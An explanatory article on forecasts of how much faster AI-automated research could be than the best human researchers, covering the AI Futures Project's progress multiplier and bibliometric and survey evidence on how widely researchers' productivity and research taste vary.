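# How much faster than the best human researchers could AI research go?

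## What it means for research to go faster than the best humans

Companies that build artificial intelligence increasingly use their own systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and, to some extent, help decide which experiments to run. If they came to do all of the research at such a company, the work might go two, ten or a thousand times as fast as it does with people, and forecasters have tried to estimate the speedup. The most explicit attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group first estimates how much better the best researchers are than ordinary ones, then how much further an AI system could extend that lead.

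"Speed-up" can refer to several quantities that differ widely, so any answer must specify which one is meant. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example from the AI company Anthropic in autumn 2025. Anthropic's models probably wrote most of the code that its staff committed, yet staff estimated that the models made them only 20 to 40 percent faster. Much faster engineering need not make research much faster either. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine AI systems that speed up coding about a hundredfold. They guess that research as a whole would then go only about five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and their results would still need interpreting.

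### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure research speed with the progress multiplier. It compares two versions of the leading AI company with the same staff and computing power, one that uses AI to speed up its research and one that is not allowed to. The multiplier is the number of weeks the company without AI needs to match one week of progress at the company with it. At a multiplier of 5, the company with AI does five weeks' work in one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original forecast in December of that year, calls the same quantity "AI R&D uplift".

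In the imagined company without AI help, people must have the ideas, choose the experiments and carry them out. They may still experiment on AI systems, since those are what the company studies, and use them to generate training data. The company has the staff that ordinary hiring trends would have produced without automation. If the baseline used the company's actual staff instead, a company could raise its multiplier by firing people.

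The multiplier describes the pace of research at one moment, from one starting point. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a company that keeps a multiplier of 2 does not keep progressing twice as fast as it used to. In an extreme case Lifland gave in AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, an AI with a multiplier of a million, working close to the limits of what algorithms can do, would make very little progress, though unaided humans in the same position would make far less. His group's first model of when AI would automate coding got this effect wrong. Correcting the error and lowering the estimates of how much the earlier AI systems would help moved the median date about two years later.

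A safe way to use the multiplier is to estimate how long humans alone would need for a particular advance, with all its difficulties, and divide that time by the multiplier. In an example Lifland gave on AXRP, work that would take humans three years takes three fifths of a year at a multiplier of 5. The three-year estimate already includes the growing difficulty of research.

Measuring AI research speed in human weeks stops working for extremely large multipliers. Unaided humans might never make some discoveries, so no number of human weeks would equal an AI week spent on them. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit they do not know how to handle this, and suggest reading such multipliers as a loose average over research that humans would do slowly and research that they would never do.

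The multiplier also covers only algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability out of the same computing power. AI also improves because companies buy more chips and train larger models on them. Forecasters combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold the computing power almost constant in both imagined companies because the two kinds of progress respond differently to faster research. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately to train a better AI, which then does better research, but it can't use a better chip design until factories can make the chips.

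Because of this choice, the multiplier overstates how much AI progress as a whole would speed up. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growth in training compute. If algorithmic progress went ten times as fast while training compute kept growing at its old rate, overall progress would go about 5.5 times as fast (half of ten plus half of one).

### Which humans the AI is faster than

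The central milestone of the 2025 forecast is the superhuman AI researcher, a system that matches the best human at AI research, completes tasks 30 times faster, and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. How much faster this is than "the best humans" depends on what you compare it to.

One such AI is by definition 30 times faster than the best individual researcher. That figure excludes the time spent waiting for experiments.

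A laboratory of these AIs has an estimated multiplier of 25 compared with today's laboratory, which has a mix of outstanding and ordinary researchers. This is lower than 30, despite the extra copies and skill, because the AI laboratory has no more computing power for experiments than the human one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a human laboratory would work about 2.5 times as fast if everyone in it were as good as its best member. An AI laboratory that works 25 times as fast as the ordinary human laboratory would then work about 10 times as fast as this improved one (25 divided by 2.5).

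So the same AI system can be described as 30, 25 or 10 times faster, but only the 10 compares it with a laboratory of the best humans. The forecast's multipliers all use an ordinary laboratory as their baseline, so they have to be divided by about 2.5 to give the stricter comparison. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for that divisor is 1.25 to 5, and that uncertainty alone means the 10 could be anywhere from 5 to 20.

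The definition has also changed. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, a superhuman AI researcher has to automate the company's coding and match the research judgement of a staff made up entirely of top researchers. It no longer has to be 30 times faster or 30 times more numerous. Multipliers for this weaker milestone need adjusting before they can be compared with the 2025 figure of 25.

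### Speed, copies and judgement

An AI laboratory can be ahead because it thinks faster, runs more copies, or judges better what to try. The definition stipulates the thirtyfold speed and the thirtyfold copies. The speed and number of copies a company could actually achieve depend on its chips and the size of its models, and comparing good human researchers with ordinary ones is little help in estimating either.

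Judgement is the only one of these advantages that forecasters estimate from how much human researchers vary. They call it research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, including choosing a laboratory's overall direction. Their models represent it as the value obtained per experiment. Lifland said on AXRP that a researcher with five times better taste gets five times more value from the same computing power for experiments.

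This makes taste unusually valuable. Very fast coders soon have to wait for chips, but choosing better experiments gets more out of every chip the company has. Lifland therefore expects most of any very sharp acceleration in AI research to come from taste.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, treats taste and engineering as a single skill. It therefore predicts when automation will arrive, but not how fast progress will be once AI surpasses the best researchers. It adds that progress after that point could be faster than the model implies if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. So regardless of whether the AI Futures Project's numbers are right, a forecast of progress beyond the best human researchers depends heavily on taste.

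### Describing the human spread

If a company's researchers are ranked by how much they get done, the median researcher is in the middle, and a researcher at the 90th percentile gets more done than 90 percent of colleagues. The median-to-best ratio is the best researcher's productivity divided by the median researcher's, and it is meaningful only for a specified group. In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, three forecasters estimated that the ratio for research taste at leading AI companies is between 4 and 4.35.

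The standard deviation measures how widely a group spreads around its average. Many traits, such as adult height, roughly follow a bell curve. On that curve, one standard deviation above the average is the 84th percentile, two is about the 97.7th, and three is about the 99.87th, which about one person in 740 exceeds.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation adds a fixed amount to the logarithm, which multiplies the value itself by a fixed factor. If the best researcher has 4 times the median taste and is three standard deviations above the median, which is about right for a company with 740 researchers, then each standard deviation multiplies taste by the cube root of 4, about 1.6. A researcher one standard deviation above the median has 1.6 times the median taste, and a researcher two above has 2.5 times.

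Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a lognormal distribution of research ability within the leading company. They doubt it fits the lower half, since companies try not to hire below a certain standard, but they ignore this complication.

Some quantities have an even longer upper tail that follows a power law, meaning that the share of cases above a value *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), where *a* is a positive constant. If *a* is 3, doubling *x* cuts the share to an eighth, however large *x* already is. Under a lognormal distribution, each further doubling cuts the share by a larger factor than the one before. Both distributions are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve.

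The table illustrates the difference with figures calculated from the formulas, which don't describe any actual group of researchers. All three curves start from the same point, where one person in 740 is above four times the median.

| Productivity | Bell curve | Lognormal | Power-law tail (constant 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 times the median | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 |
| Above 8 times the median | 1 in 780 billion | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 5,900 |
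| Above 16 times the median | practically never | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 47,000 |

A company of 740 people would probably employ nobody above eight times the median under any of these curves. Its staff records would therefore give little evidence about which curve holds at the higher multiples the forecast has to cover.

The next milestone is the superintelligent AI researcher. On a logarithmic scale, its lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, which means the ratio is squared. If the best researcher is 4 times as good as the median, the superintelligent AI researcher is 16 times as good as the best and 64 times as good as the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland's written definition also uses the phrase "2 doublings", which would be a different quantity, but their calculation squares the ratio. The 2025 version keeps the thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold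 copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland give it a multiplier of 250, compared with 25 for the superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 for an AI vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

In its later model, the AI Futures Project expresses the same gap in standard deviations. If the best human is three above the median, the superintelligent AI researcher is nine above it. On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion would be that far above the median. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so the definition uses researchers drawn from an imaginary, endless supply of parallel Earths.

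### Best guesses and bounds

A best guess is a forecaster's central estimate, and the truth may well be higher or lower. It should still lie between the lower and upper bounds. These three values can differ widely even for a quantity that exists today. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 update, Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI made software engineers at AI companies twice as fast. He treated 1.04 times, the low end of a METR study's result, as something like a lower bound. METR thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff in an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 reported an average speedup of 4 times, but Kokotajlo thought they probably overestimated their gains.

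Upper bounds are rarer. Speaking from memory on AXRP, Lifland gave one from his group's newer model, in which unlimited coding labour speeds up research by about 15 times if research taste and experiment compute stay the same. That limit holds only if the model is right.

Most of the published figures, including the multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000, are best guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their forecast relies substantially on intuition, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the numbers in its later model. The true values may also fall outside the ranges given with these figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 90 percent range of 3.4 to 10 for the calculation behind the fivefold speed-up from AI coders, but they add that this range assumes the model is correct and that their real uncertainty is wider.

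## How much human researchers differ in output

Most of the evidence on how much researchers differ comes from publication counts, which people have been collecting for a century. Nobody has measured research taste across a large population.

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the entries for each name under A and B in the name index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916. He found 6,891 authors with 22,934 papers between them. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) reworked his data. About 58 percent of the authors had a single paper, while the most prolific, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346.

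Lotka found that the number of authors with exactly *x* papers fell roughly as 1/*x*², a pattern now called Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. His fitted exponent was 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for a second list of 1,325 physicists, taken from a history of outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900. The power-law constant in the previous section describes the share of people *above* a value, so it is one lower than this kind of exponent. An exponent of 2 therefore corresponds to a constant of 1, which is a very heavy tail because doubling the number of papers only halves the share of authors above it.

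He got these exponents by plotting both quantities on logarithmic scales and fitting a straight line. He left out the chemists with more than 30 papers, who wrote 17 percent of the total, because their numbers fluctuated too much. The line fits poorly above 30 papers. Under an exact inverse-square law, about twelve of his 6,891 chemists would have written 346 papers or more, but only Abderhalden did.

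Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications*, tested Lotka's law on artificial intelligence research. They searched Web of Science for "artificial intelligence" and tabulated 23,460 authors who published from 2008 to 2017, 81 percent of whom had only one paper. They estimated an exponent of 2.84, which makes very prolific authors much rarer than Lotka's exponent of 2 does. They also claim that the inverse-square law holds for the field, but their own test rules that out. The predicted and actual shares of authors differ by as much as 20 percentage points with an exponent of 2, and by less than one with 2.84. Even 2.84 predicts too many prolific authors, about 150 with ten or more papers, when their table has 65. The search also missed papers that didn't match the phrase, so a prolific machine-learning researcher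 could easily appear in the table with only one or two papers.

### Shockley's multiplication

Lotka's lists mix lifelong scientists with people who published once and left. The physicist William Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, instead looked at the staff of research institutions, including 88 people at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. He found that publication rates followed a lognormal distribution and that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they can run a mile or speak.

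The factor of fifty is the ratio of the fastest researcher's output to the slowest's. If output is lognormally distributed, the two should be roughly equally far from the median on a logarithmic scale, so the fastest would publish about seven times as much as the median researcher (the square root of fifty).

Shockley explained the large differences as a product of small ones. To publish a paper, a researcher has to get through a series of steps, and the rate of publishing is proportional to the chances of success at each step multiplied together. A blog post about the article, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, lists his eight steps:

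1. thinking of a good problem
2. being able to work on it
3. recognising a worthwhile result
4. deciding when to stop and write up
5. writing adequately
6. profiting from criticism
7. having the determination to submit the paper
8. persisting with the changes that a journal wants

Suppose one researcher is 50 percent better than another at every step. After two steps the advantage is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. After four it is about 5, and after all eight it is about 26. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) works through a version with ten steps, which gives an advantage of about 58. Because the steps multiply, someone who is hopeless at one of them publishes almost nothing, however good they are at the other seven.

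The same model explains the lognormal shape. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the distribution of a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve.

Very few people are 50 percent better at everything, so the size of the spread depends on how correlated the abilities are. Suppose that one standard deviation in each ability multiplies a person's success at that step by 1.3. If the eight abilities are independent, strengths and weaknesses partly cancel, and one standard deviation in total output is a factor of only 2.1. The best person in a thousand then publishes about 10 times as much as the median. If the abilities are perfectly correlated, so that someone good at one step is equally good at the others, that person publishes about 650 times as much. Real abilities presumably fall somewhere between these cases, but the model doesn't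 determine where.

Zener (1968) tried to infer the number of independent factors behind a publication curve from the curve's shape. His method gives a unique answer only if one assumes how each factor varies. In his typical example, over a third of the staff published nothing in four years, which no lognormal curve can reproduce.

### From a fitted curve to the best researcher

A lognormal fit has two parameters, the average *m* and the standard deviation *s* of the natural logarithm of output. The median output is e^*m*, and someone whose log output is *z* standard deviations above the average produces e^(*sz*) times the median. One person in a thousand is more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average, so the ratio of the one-in-a-thousand researcher's output to the median is e^(3.09*s*), which depends only on *s*.

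The largest of these datasets is from *Publish or perish*, by Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst, which counts the papers of more than 3 million authors from 1969 to 2004 in INSPEC, a database covering physics, electrical engineering and computing. The paper's lognormal fit (*m* = 0.43, *s* = 1.69) puts the median at 1.5 papers and the one-in-a-thousand author at about 285, or 185 times the median.

The ratio of 185 largely compares long careers with very short ones, so it doesn't show a 185-fold difference in ability. The median author wrote one or two papers, quite possibly as a student, and then did something else. Fronczak and colleagues attribute the fat tail to people who published for at least 18 years.

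The lognormal fit also becomes implausible at very high counts. It predicts that about one author in a million, or three of the 3 million, wrote more than 4,700 papers, which is 130 a year for 36 years. Fronczak and colleagues found that a combination of two power laws also fits their data very well, with an exponent of 1.67 for low and middling counts and 2.87 for extreme ones. If the steeper power law applied from 285 papers upward, the one-in-a-million threshold would be about 11,500 papers. Some of the most prolific "authors" in such a database are probably several people with the same surname and initials.

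A narrower group gives a much smaller ratio. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues, 2026) covers 26,876 researchers who held a competitive Brazilian fellowship between 2001 and 2023, each with at least ten articles published over ten years or more. The fit has *m* = 4.22 and *s* = 0.75. The median fellow has 68 publications and the one-in-a-thousand fellow has about 690, or 10 times as many. Some of this spread comes from differences between fields, since the median is 126 papers in the health sciences and 36 in linguistics, literature and the arts.

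Splitting the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so that each author of a four-author paper gets a quarter of a paper, changes the counts again. Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009) did this in *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* for about 350,000 articles and 600,000 author names in six leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Using only careers that seemed complete, they fitted a lognormal curve to most authors, with *s* between 0.7 and 1.0 depending on the journal, and a power law to roughly the top 8 percent, with exponents between 2.35 and 2.74.

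The median author in *Nature* has 0.27 paper shares, roughly one author's share of a paper with three or four authors. With the power-law tail, the one-in-a-thousand author has about 45 times as much, compared with the 22 times they would have if the lognormal curve held all the way up.

The table puts these results side by side. The ratios follow from the published fits.

| Group and fitted curve | Median | One in a thousand | Ratio |
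|---|---|---|---|
| Any authors who follow Lotka's inverse-square law | 1 paper | about 600 papers | about 600 |
| INSPEC authors, lognormal | 1.5 papers | 285 papers | 185 |
| *Nature* authors, lognormal with power-law tail | 0.27 shares | 12 shares | 45 |
| AI authors, power law with exponent 2.84 | 1 paper | 28 papers | 28 |
| *Nature* authors, lognormal throughout | 0.27 shares | 6 shares | 22 |
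| Brazilian fellows, lognormal | 68 papers | 690 papers | 10 |

Most of the variation comes from who is in the group. The ratio is largest where the median author barely took part in research, and smallest among people a committee had already selected for sustained work. Leading AI companies also select their researchers, so the Brazilian fellows are the closest match in the table. Their ratio of 10 is still more than twice the ratio of about 4 that forecasters assume for research taste at such companies.

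Part of that gap may exist because publishing takes more than taste. Three of Shockley's steps resemble research taste: thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and deciding when to stop. Suppose again that one standard deviation at each step is a factor of 1.3 and that the steps are independent. All eight steps together then give a ratio of 10, as among the Brazilian fellows, and the three taste steps alone give a ratio of 4. The two figures can therefore be consistent, but this is weak evidence that either is right, since the 1.3 is assumed and these studies did not measure the steps separately.

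### Job performance and programmers

Researchers who study job performance outside science also disagree about the shape of its distribution. Psychologists long assumed that it follows a bell curve. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that individual performance follows a power law instead.

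They mainly compared a power law with a bell curve, leaving out the lognormal and other skewed shapes. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, objected that much of the skew came from the choice of measure. If you count only rare successes, such as major awards or articles in a few top journals, most people score zero or one and a few score many, even if their everyday performance differs much less. Aguinis, with Joo and Bradley, later compared a wider range of curves in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017) and found that curves with lighter tails than a pure power law fitted most samples better.

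The objection about measures applies to the *Nature* figures above. A scientist who has published once in *Nature* counts as a median author in those figures, even if they publish steadily elsewhere.

Researchers studying programmers can give everyone the same task and time it, so they don't have to count successes. Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968) had experienced programmers debug the same programs and reported the famous figure that the slowest took up to 28 times as long as the fastest. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading*, pointed out that this figure mixes people who worked under different conditions, some interacting with the computer directly and others not. It also depends on the two most extreme people in a sample of only twelve, so one person's unusually bad day can double it. Prechelt compared typical slow programmers with typical fast ones in a much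 larger set of timed experiments and found far smaller ratios.

Timed tasks measure speed more directly than paper counts do, but they mostly test execution. Someone else has already chosen the problem and knows that it has a solution, so the tasks leave out most of what forecasters mean by taste.

### What paper counts leave out

A forecaster wants to know how much more progress one researcher would make than another given the same time and resources. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of this for several reasons, most of which probably exaggerate the differences between researchers.

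A count of 690 papers doesn't measure what one person could do alone, because full counts credit every author with the whole paper. In *Physical Review Letters*, one of the six journals that Petersen and colleagues studied, the average article had 9.1 authors. Among the Brazilian fellows, Frota and colleagues found that the number of different coauthors rises as the number of papers to the power of 1.3, so a fellow with 10 times the median output would have about 20 times as many coauthors as a fellow with median output, or roughly 1,600.

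Frota and colleagues argue that productivity attracts collaborators more than collaborators create productivity. They infer this from asymmetries in how productivity and the number of collaborators vary together. They didn't follow changes over time or intervene in anyone's career, so they can't establish how much a researcher would publish with fewer coauthors. They also cite a study of economists which found that coauthorship raises output. Petersen and colleagues split the credit for a paper equally among its coauthors, which avoids double counting but gives the person who had the idea the same share as the person who ran a routine measurement.

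**Seniority and date.** Older researchers have had longer to publish, and they also publish faster. Fronczak and colleagues followed groups of INSPEC authors who began publishing in the same year and stayed active for at least 18 years. By their fitted equations, the group that began in 1975 went from 0.39 papers a year at the start to 0.84 after 18 years. The group that began in 1987 went from 0.35 to about 2.5, three times the earlier group's rate at the same career stage. Better tools, larger teams and stronger pressure to publish seem more likely explanations for this difference than a threefold rise in research ability in twelve years.

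**Cumulative advantage.** An early success brings funding, students and reputation, which make the next success easier. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more. It can create large differences between researchers who started out equal or nearly so.

In *Power-Law Distributions, the H-Index, and Google Scholar (GS) Citations*, Bensman, Daugherty and colleagues (2014) describe why compounding luck is hard to separate from ability. In 1920 two British statisticians, Greenwood and Yule, explained the uneven number of accidents among munitions workers by supposing that each worker had her own fixed accident rate. A few years later Eggenberger and Pólya modelled draws from an urn of coloured balls. They put each drawn ball back with another of the same colour, which made that colour more likely to be drawn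 again. Both models lead to exactly the same distribution, the negative binomial. A skewed set of paper counts could therefore come from researchers who differed from the start or from researchers whose luck compounded, and we can't tell which from the shape of the curve.

If advantage compounds, differences in output between researchers should grow as they age. Frota and colleagues tested this with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same output and 1 when one person has all of it. Among the fellows, the index for publications is about 0.4, and it rises by 0.019 for every ten years since the doctorate. On a lognormal curve, that rise would move the one-in-a-thousand ratio from about 10 to about 11.5. So the effect seems real but modest within this group, at least after the doctorate. However, the comparison is between people of different ages in one dataset, and it doesn't capture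 advantages gained before winning the fellowship.

As another sign of it, Petersen and colleagues report that the average wait between an author's papers in a journal gets shorter as the author publishes more there. The average wait between the first and second papers is 2.2 years in *Cell* and 3 years in *Nature*. But only fast publishers reach a twentieth or thirtieth paper, so the average would fall even if no individual sped up.

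Papers differ enormously in importance. Petersen and colleagues ranked authors in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by citations, adjusted for age and split among coauthors. The third-ranked author had only one paper, while the top two had 59 and 28. Ranking by number of papers would have put that author level with the least productive authors in the database.

Citations are a better guide to importance, but they depend more on luck. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra et al., 2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. It models the impact of each paper as a random draw multiplied by a factor *Q*, which is specific to the scientist and stays about the same throughout a career. If the model is right, *Q* reflects research skill more closely than total citations do, because averaging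 over many papers removes much of the luck. *Q* may still partly reflect working in a famous laboratory or a fashionable field, which can also last a whole career.

Data from Petersen and colleagues support the same conclusion. They found more very successful careers than they would expect from the number of very successful papers if each researcher's papers were drawn at random from a common pool. Researchers must therefore differ in some persistent way, whether in ability or accumulated advantage.

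Citations measure the attention of other scientists. The practical value of research could be distributed still more unevenly, but hardly anyone has usable data on it. In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber used film revenues as a stand-in, reasoning that research and filmmaking both depend on talent, investment and luck. The top film of 1993 earned almost forty times as much as the hundredth. This is some evidence about markets where the winner takes most of the sales, but I don't expect it to tell us much about researchers.

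A scientist with a large grant can hire people to run more experiments, so a paper count mixes skill with funding. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) tries to separate the two by using researchers' survey answers about their willingness to pay to estimate how productive each believes they are and how heavily their work depends on funding. The productivity estimates are still strongly skewed, which is some evidence that researchers differ widely even after accounting for funding. But the estimates measure researchers' beliefs about their own productivity, so some of the spread comes from differences in self-confidence.

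Paper counts could also understate the lead of someone with exceptional judgement who publishes little, because ten routine papers count for more than one that opens a field, and a good idea given to a colleague counts for nothing. Among researchers of similar age with similar resources, it isn't clear whether these errors are larger than the ones that overstate differences.

### Lognormal or power law

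The table above includes both kinds of curve, and for *Nature* the choice between them doubles the ratio. But the two curves can look almost the same over the range a dataset covers.

On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and its steepness is the exponent. A lognormal curve bends downwards. Its steepness at *x* papers is

1 + (ln *x* − *m*) / *s*².

When *s* is large, the steepness changes slowly and the bend is hard to see. In the INSPEC fit, for example, where *m* = 0.43 and *s* = 1.69, the lognormal curve has a steepness of 1.66 at 10 papers and 2.85 at 300. The two power laws that Fronczak and colleagues fitted to the same data have exponents of 1.67 and 2.87, so their two straight lines may follow different stretches of one gently bending curve. Sornette and Zajdenweber point out that people can mistake a wide lognormal for a power law over quite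 a large range.

The bend is obvious when the lognormal is narrow. Among the Brazilian fellows, where *s* is 0.75, the steepness rises from 1 at the median to about 5 at ten times the median, so no single straight line can fit the curve.

The top of the distribution would be the best place to test whether output follows a power law, but even a sample of 10,000 researchers has only about ten people in the one-in-a-thousand range, and their exact publication counts depend heavily on chance. Lotka left such people out and fitted a straight line to the rest. The line explains 99 percent of the variation in his chart, but Bensman and Smolinsky point out that the statisticians Clauset, Shalizi and Newman have since shown this method to be unreliable, partly because a good straight-line fit over a limited range doesn't rule out other curves. Ahmad and colleagues used the same kind of fit for AI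 authors, on counts from one to ten papers. Their exponent of 2.84 is a reasonable summary of how many people write two or three AI papers, but it is weak evidence about the best researchers in the field.

Heavy power laws also make averages unstable. If the constant for the share above a value is below 2, the variance is infinite in theory, and in practice the measured variance keeps rising as the sample grows. The constant is below 2 for all six journals, for AI authors and for the upper part of INSPEC, so the spread measured in one group is a poor guide to the spread in a group ten times the size.

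Frota and colleagues used a stricter test than looking for a straight line. They generated 10,000 artificial samples from their fitted lognormal curve and measured how far each one deviated from its own best fit. Of these samples, 46 percent deviated more than the real data did, so the real data are consistent with a lognormal distribution. The lognormal also fitted better than every alternative they tried. This is the best evidence here that output is lognormal among researchers with established careers.

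The test is much less informative about the very best researchers. It measures the largest gap between the predicted and actual share of people below any number of papers. In a sample of 26,876, chance alone produces a gap of three or four thousandths. The top one in a thousand are 27 people, and if all of them had published twice as much, the predicted and actual shares at that end would have shifted by at most one thousandth, so the test could miss a power-law tail confined to those 27 people.

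## How much researchers at leading AI companies differ

The AI Futures Project asked people who had worked at leading AI companies how much researchers there differ. Paper counts can't measure this because much of the work at these companies never appears in a journal.

### The survey of eight

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland questioned friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They give only a paraphrase of their question, which asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Before seeing any answers, they guessed 4 times faster. Eight people answered, and the median answer was 6.25 times faster.

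Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, accounted for a factor of 3.25. If taste and engineering skill multiply, engineering accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9. Once AI systems do all the engineering, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect other skills to limit progress, so they use 3.25 for the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher.

The 6.25 is how many times faster an imaginary company staffed entirely by top researchers would be than one staffed entirely by median ones. A real company has a mixture, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that its speed is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Bringing everyone up to the level of the best would therefore make it 2.5 times faster (the square root of 6.25).

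The estimated speedup depends heavily on the halfway assumption. In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project instead treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste. If the same rule held for research ability as a whole, and ability were lognormally distributed with a one-in-a-thousand researcher 6.25 times as good as the median, the average would be only 1.2 times the median. Making everyone as good as the best would then speed the company up 5.2 times, about twice the 2.5 in the earlier forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher would also roughly double, because both of the methods they relied on for it include the factor of 2.5.

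Which rule is better depends on how much influence the best researchers already have. If they choose the company's direction and everyone else carries it out, the company already gets much of the benefit of their taste, and the halfway assumption is reasonable. If each researcher mostly runs their own experiments, the average is more accurate. The AI Futures Project had planned to replace the average in its later model but ran out of time.

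### The survey of twelve and the figure of 3.7

In the December 2025 model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, slightly more than the 3.25 from the first survey. If taste is lognormally distributed, its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.42 (ln 3.7 divided by 3.09, the number of standard deviations between the median and the 99.9th percentile), so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

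A later survey of twelve people gives some evidence on whether the lognormal shape is right. If it is, the logarithmic gain per standard deviation should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top researcher as from the median to the top researcher. Across respondents, the median ratio of the first gain to the second was 1.01 if they were thinking of a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they were thinking of 100.

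For comparison, with 1,000 researchers and a top researcher 3.7 times as good as the median, a bell curve would give about 0.73 and a pure power law about 1.27. The answers therefore favour the lognormal, but not by much. The three curves differ mainly at the 90th percentile, where a researcher is 1.4 times as good as the median under the power law, 1.7 times under the lognormal and 2.1 times under the bell curve. Probably no one can judge their colleagues that precisely, and rounding an answer to 1.5 or 2 could easily shift the result from one curve towards another. The group urges a lot of caution about these results.

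### Why the spread is narrower than for papers

The table compares these estimates with two of the publication datasets. It treats the best researcher at a company as one in a thousand and assumes a lognormal distribution throughout.

| Group | What varies | Standard deviation of the logarithm | Factor per standard deviation | One in a thousand, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSPEC authors | papers | 1.69 | 5.4 | 185 |
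| Brazilian fellows | papers | 0.75 | 2.1 | 10 |
| AI company staff, survey of eight | all research ability | 0.59 | 1.8 | 6.25 |
| AI company staff, December 2025 model | taste | 0.42 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| AI company staff, survey of eight | taste | 0.38 | 1.5 | 3.25 |

Part of the difference comes from comparing taste with total output. The better comparison for the fellows' figure of 10 is 6.25, the estimate for research ability as a whole, which is fairly close given how rough both figures are. Kokotajlo and Lifland also hold the company's computing power fixed, which removes the advantage of better funding.

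Hiring could explain the rest. Suppose output across a whole field had the same spread as among the Brazilian fellows, and a company hired exactly the top 10 percent. Its median employee would be at the field's 95th percentile and its one-in-a-thousand employee at the 99.99th. The one-in-a-thousand employee would produce 4.7 times as much as the median employee, compared with 10 times for the same two ranks in the whole field. If the company hired only the top 1 percent, the ratio would fall to 3.5. Real companies can't identify talent that reliably, and some excellent researchers prefer to work elsewhere, so hiring should narrow the spread less than this.

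Researchers within a company could therefore differ little in taste even if researchers worldwide differ a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. If the company's best researcher has 3.7 times the taste of its median researcher, as in the later model, the best would have between 11 and 37 times the taste of the worldwide median.

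The respondents may also have given cautiously low answers, because it sounds absurd to say that one colleague is 50 times as good as another, even if some researchers have had ideas worth that much. But people can also exaggerate how good the best researchers are, because they remember who was behind a famous result and forget how much luck it took. It isn't obvious which error is larger. The median answer in the first survey was higher than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, which is slight evidence against extreme caution.

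### How far to trust the surveys

Eight answers would leave a wide margin of error even if the respondents were a random sample. The 93 percent confidence interval for the median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. *Takeoff Forecast* gives the median but not the individual answers, so the width of that interval is unknown.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use a March 2024 survey that asked a similar question. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, and estimated how much faster AI progress would go. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. When the same people estimated each cause of the speedup separately, the products of their estimates had a geometric mean of 14. Breaking a question into parts can therefore change the answer nearly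 threefold, which is a reason to be careful with the figure of 3.25 for experiment selection.

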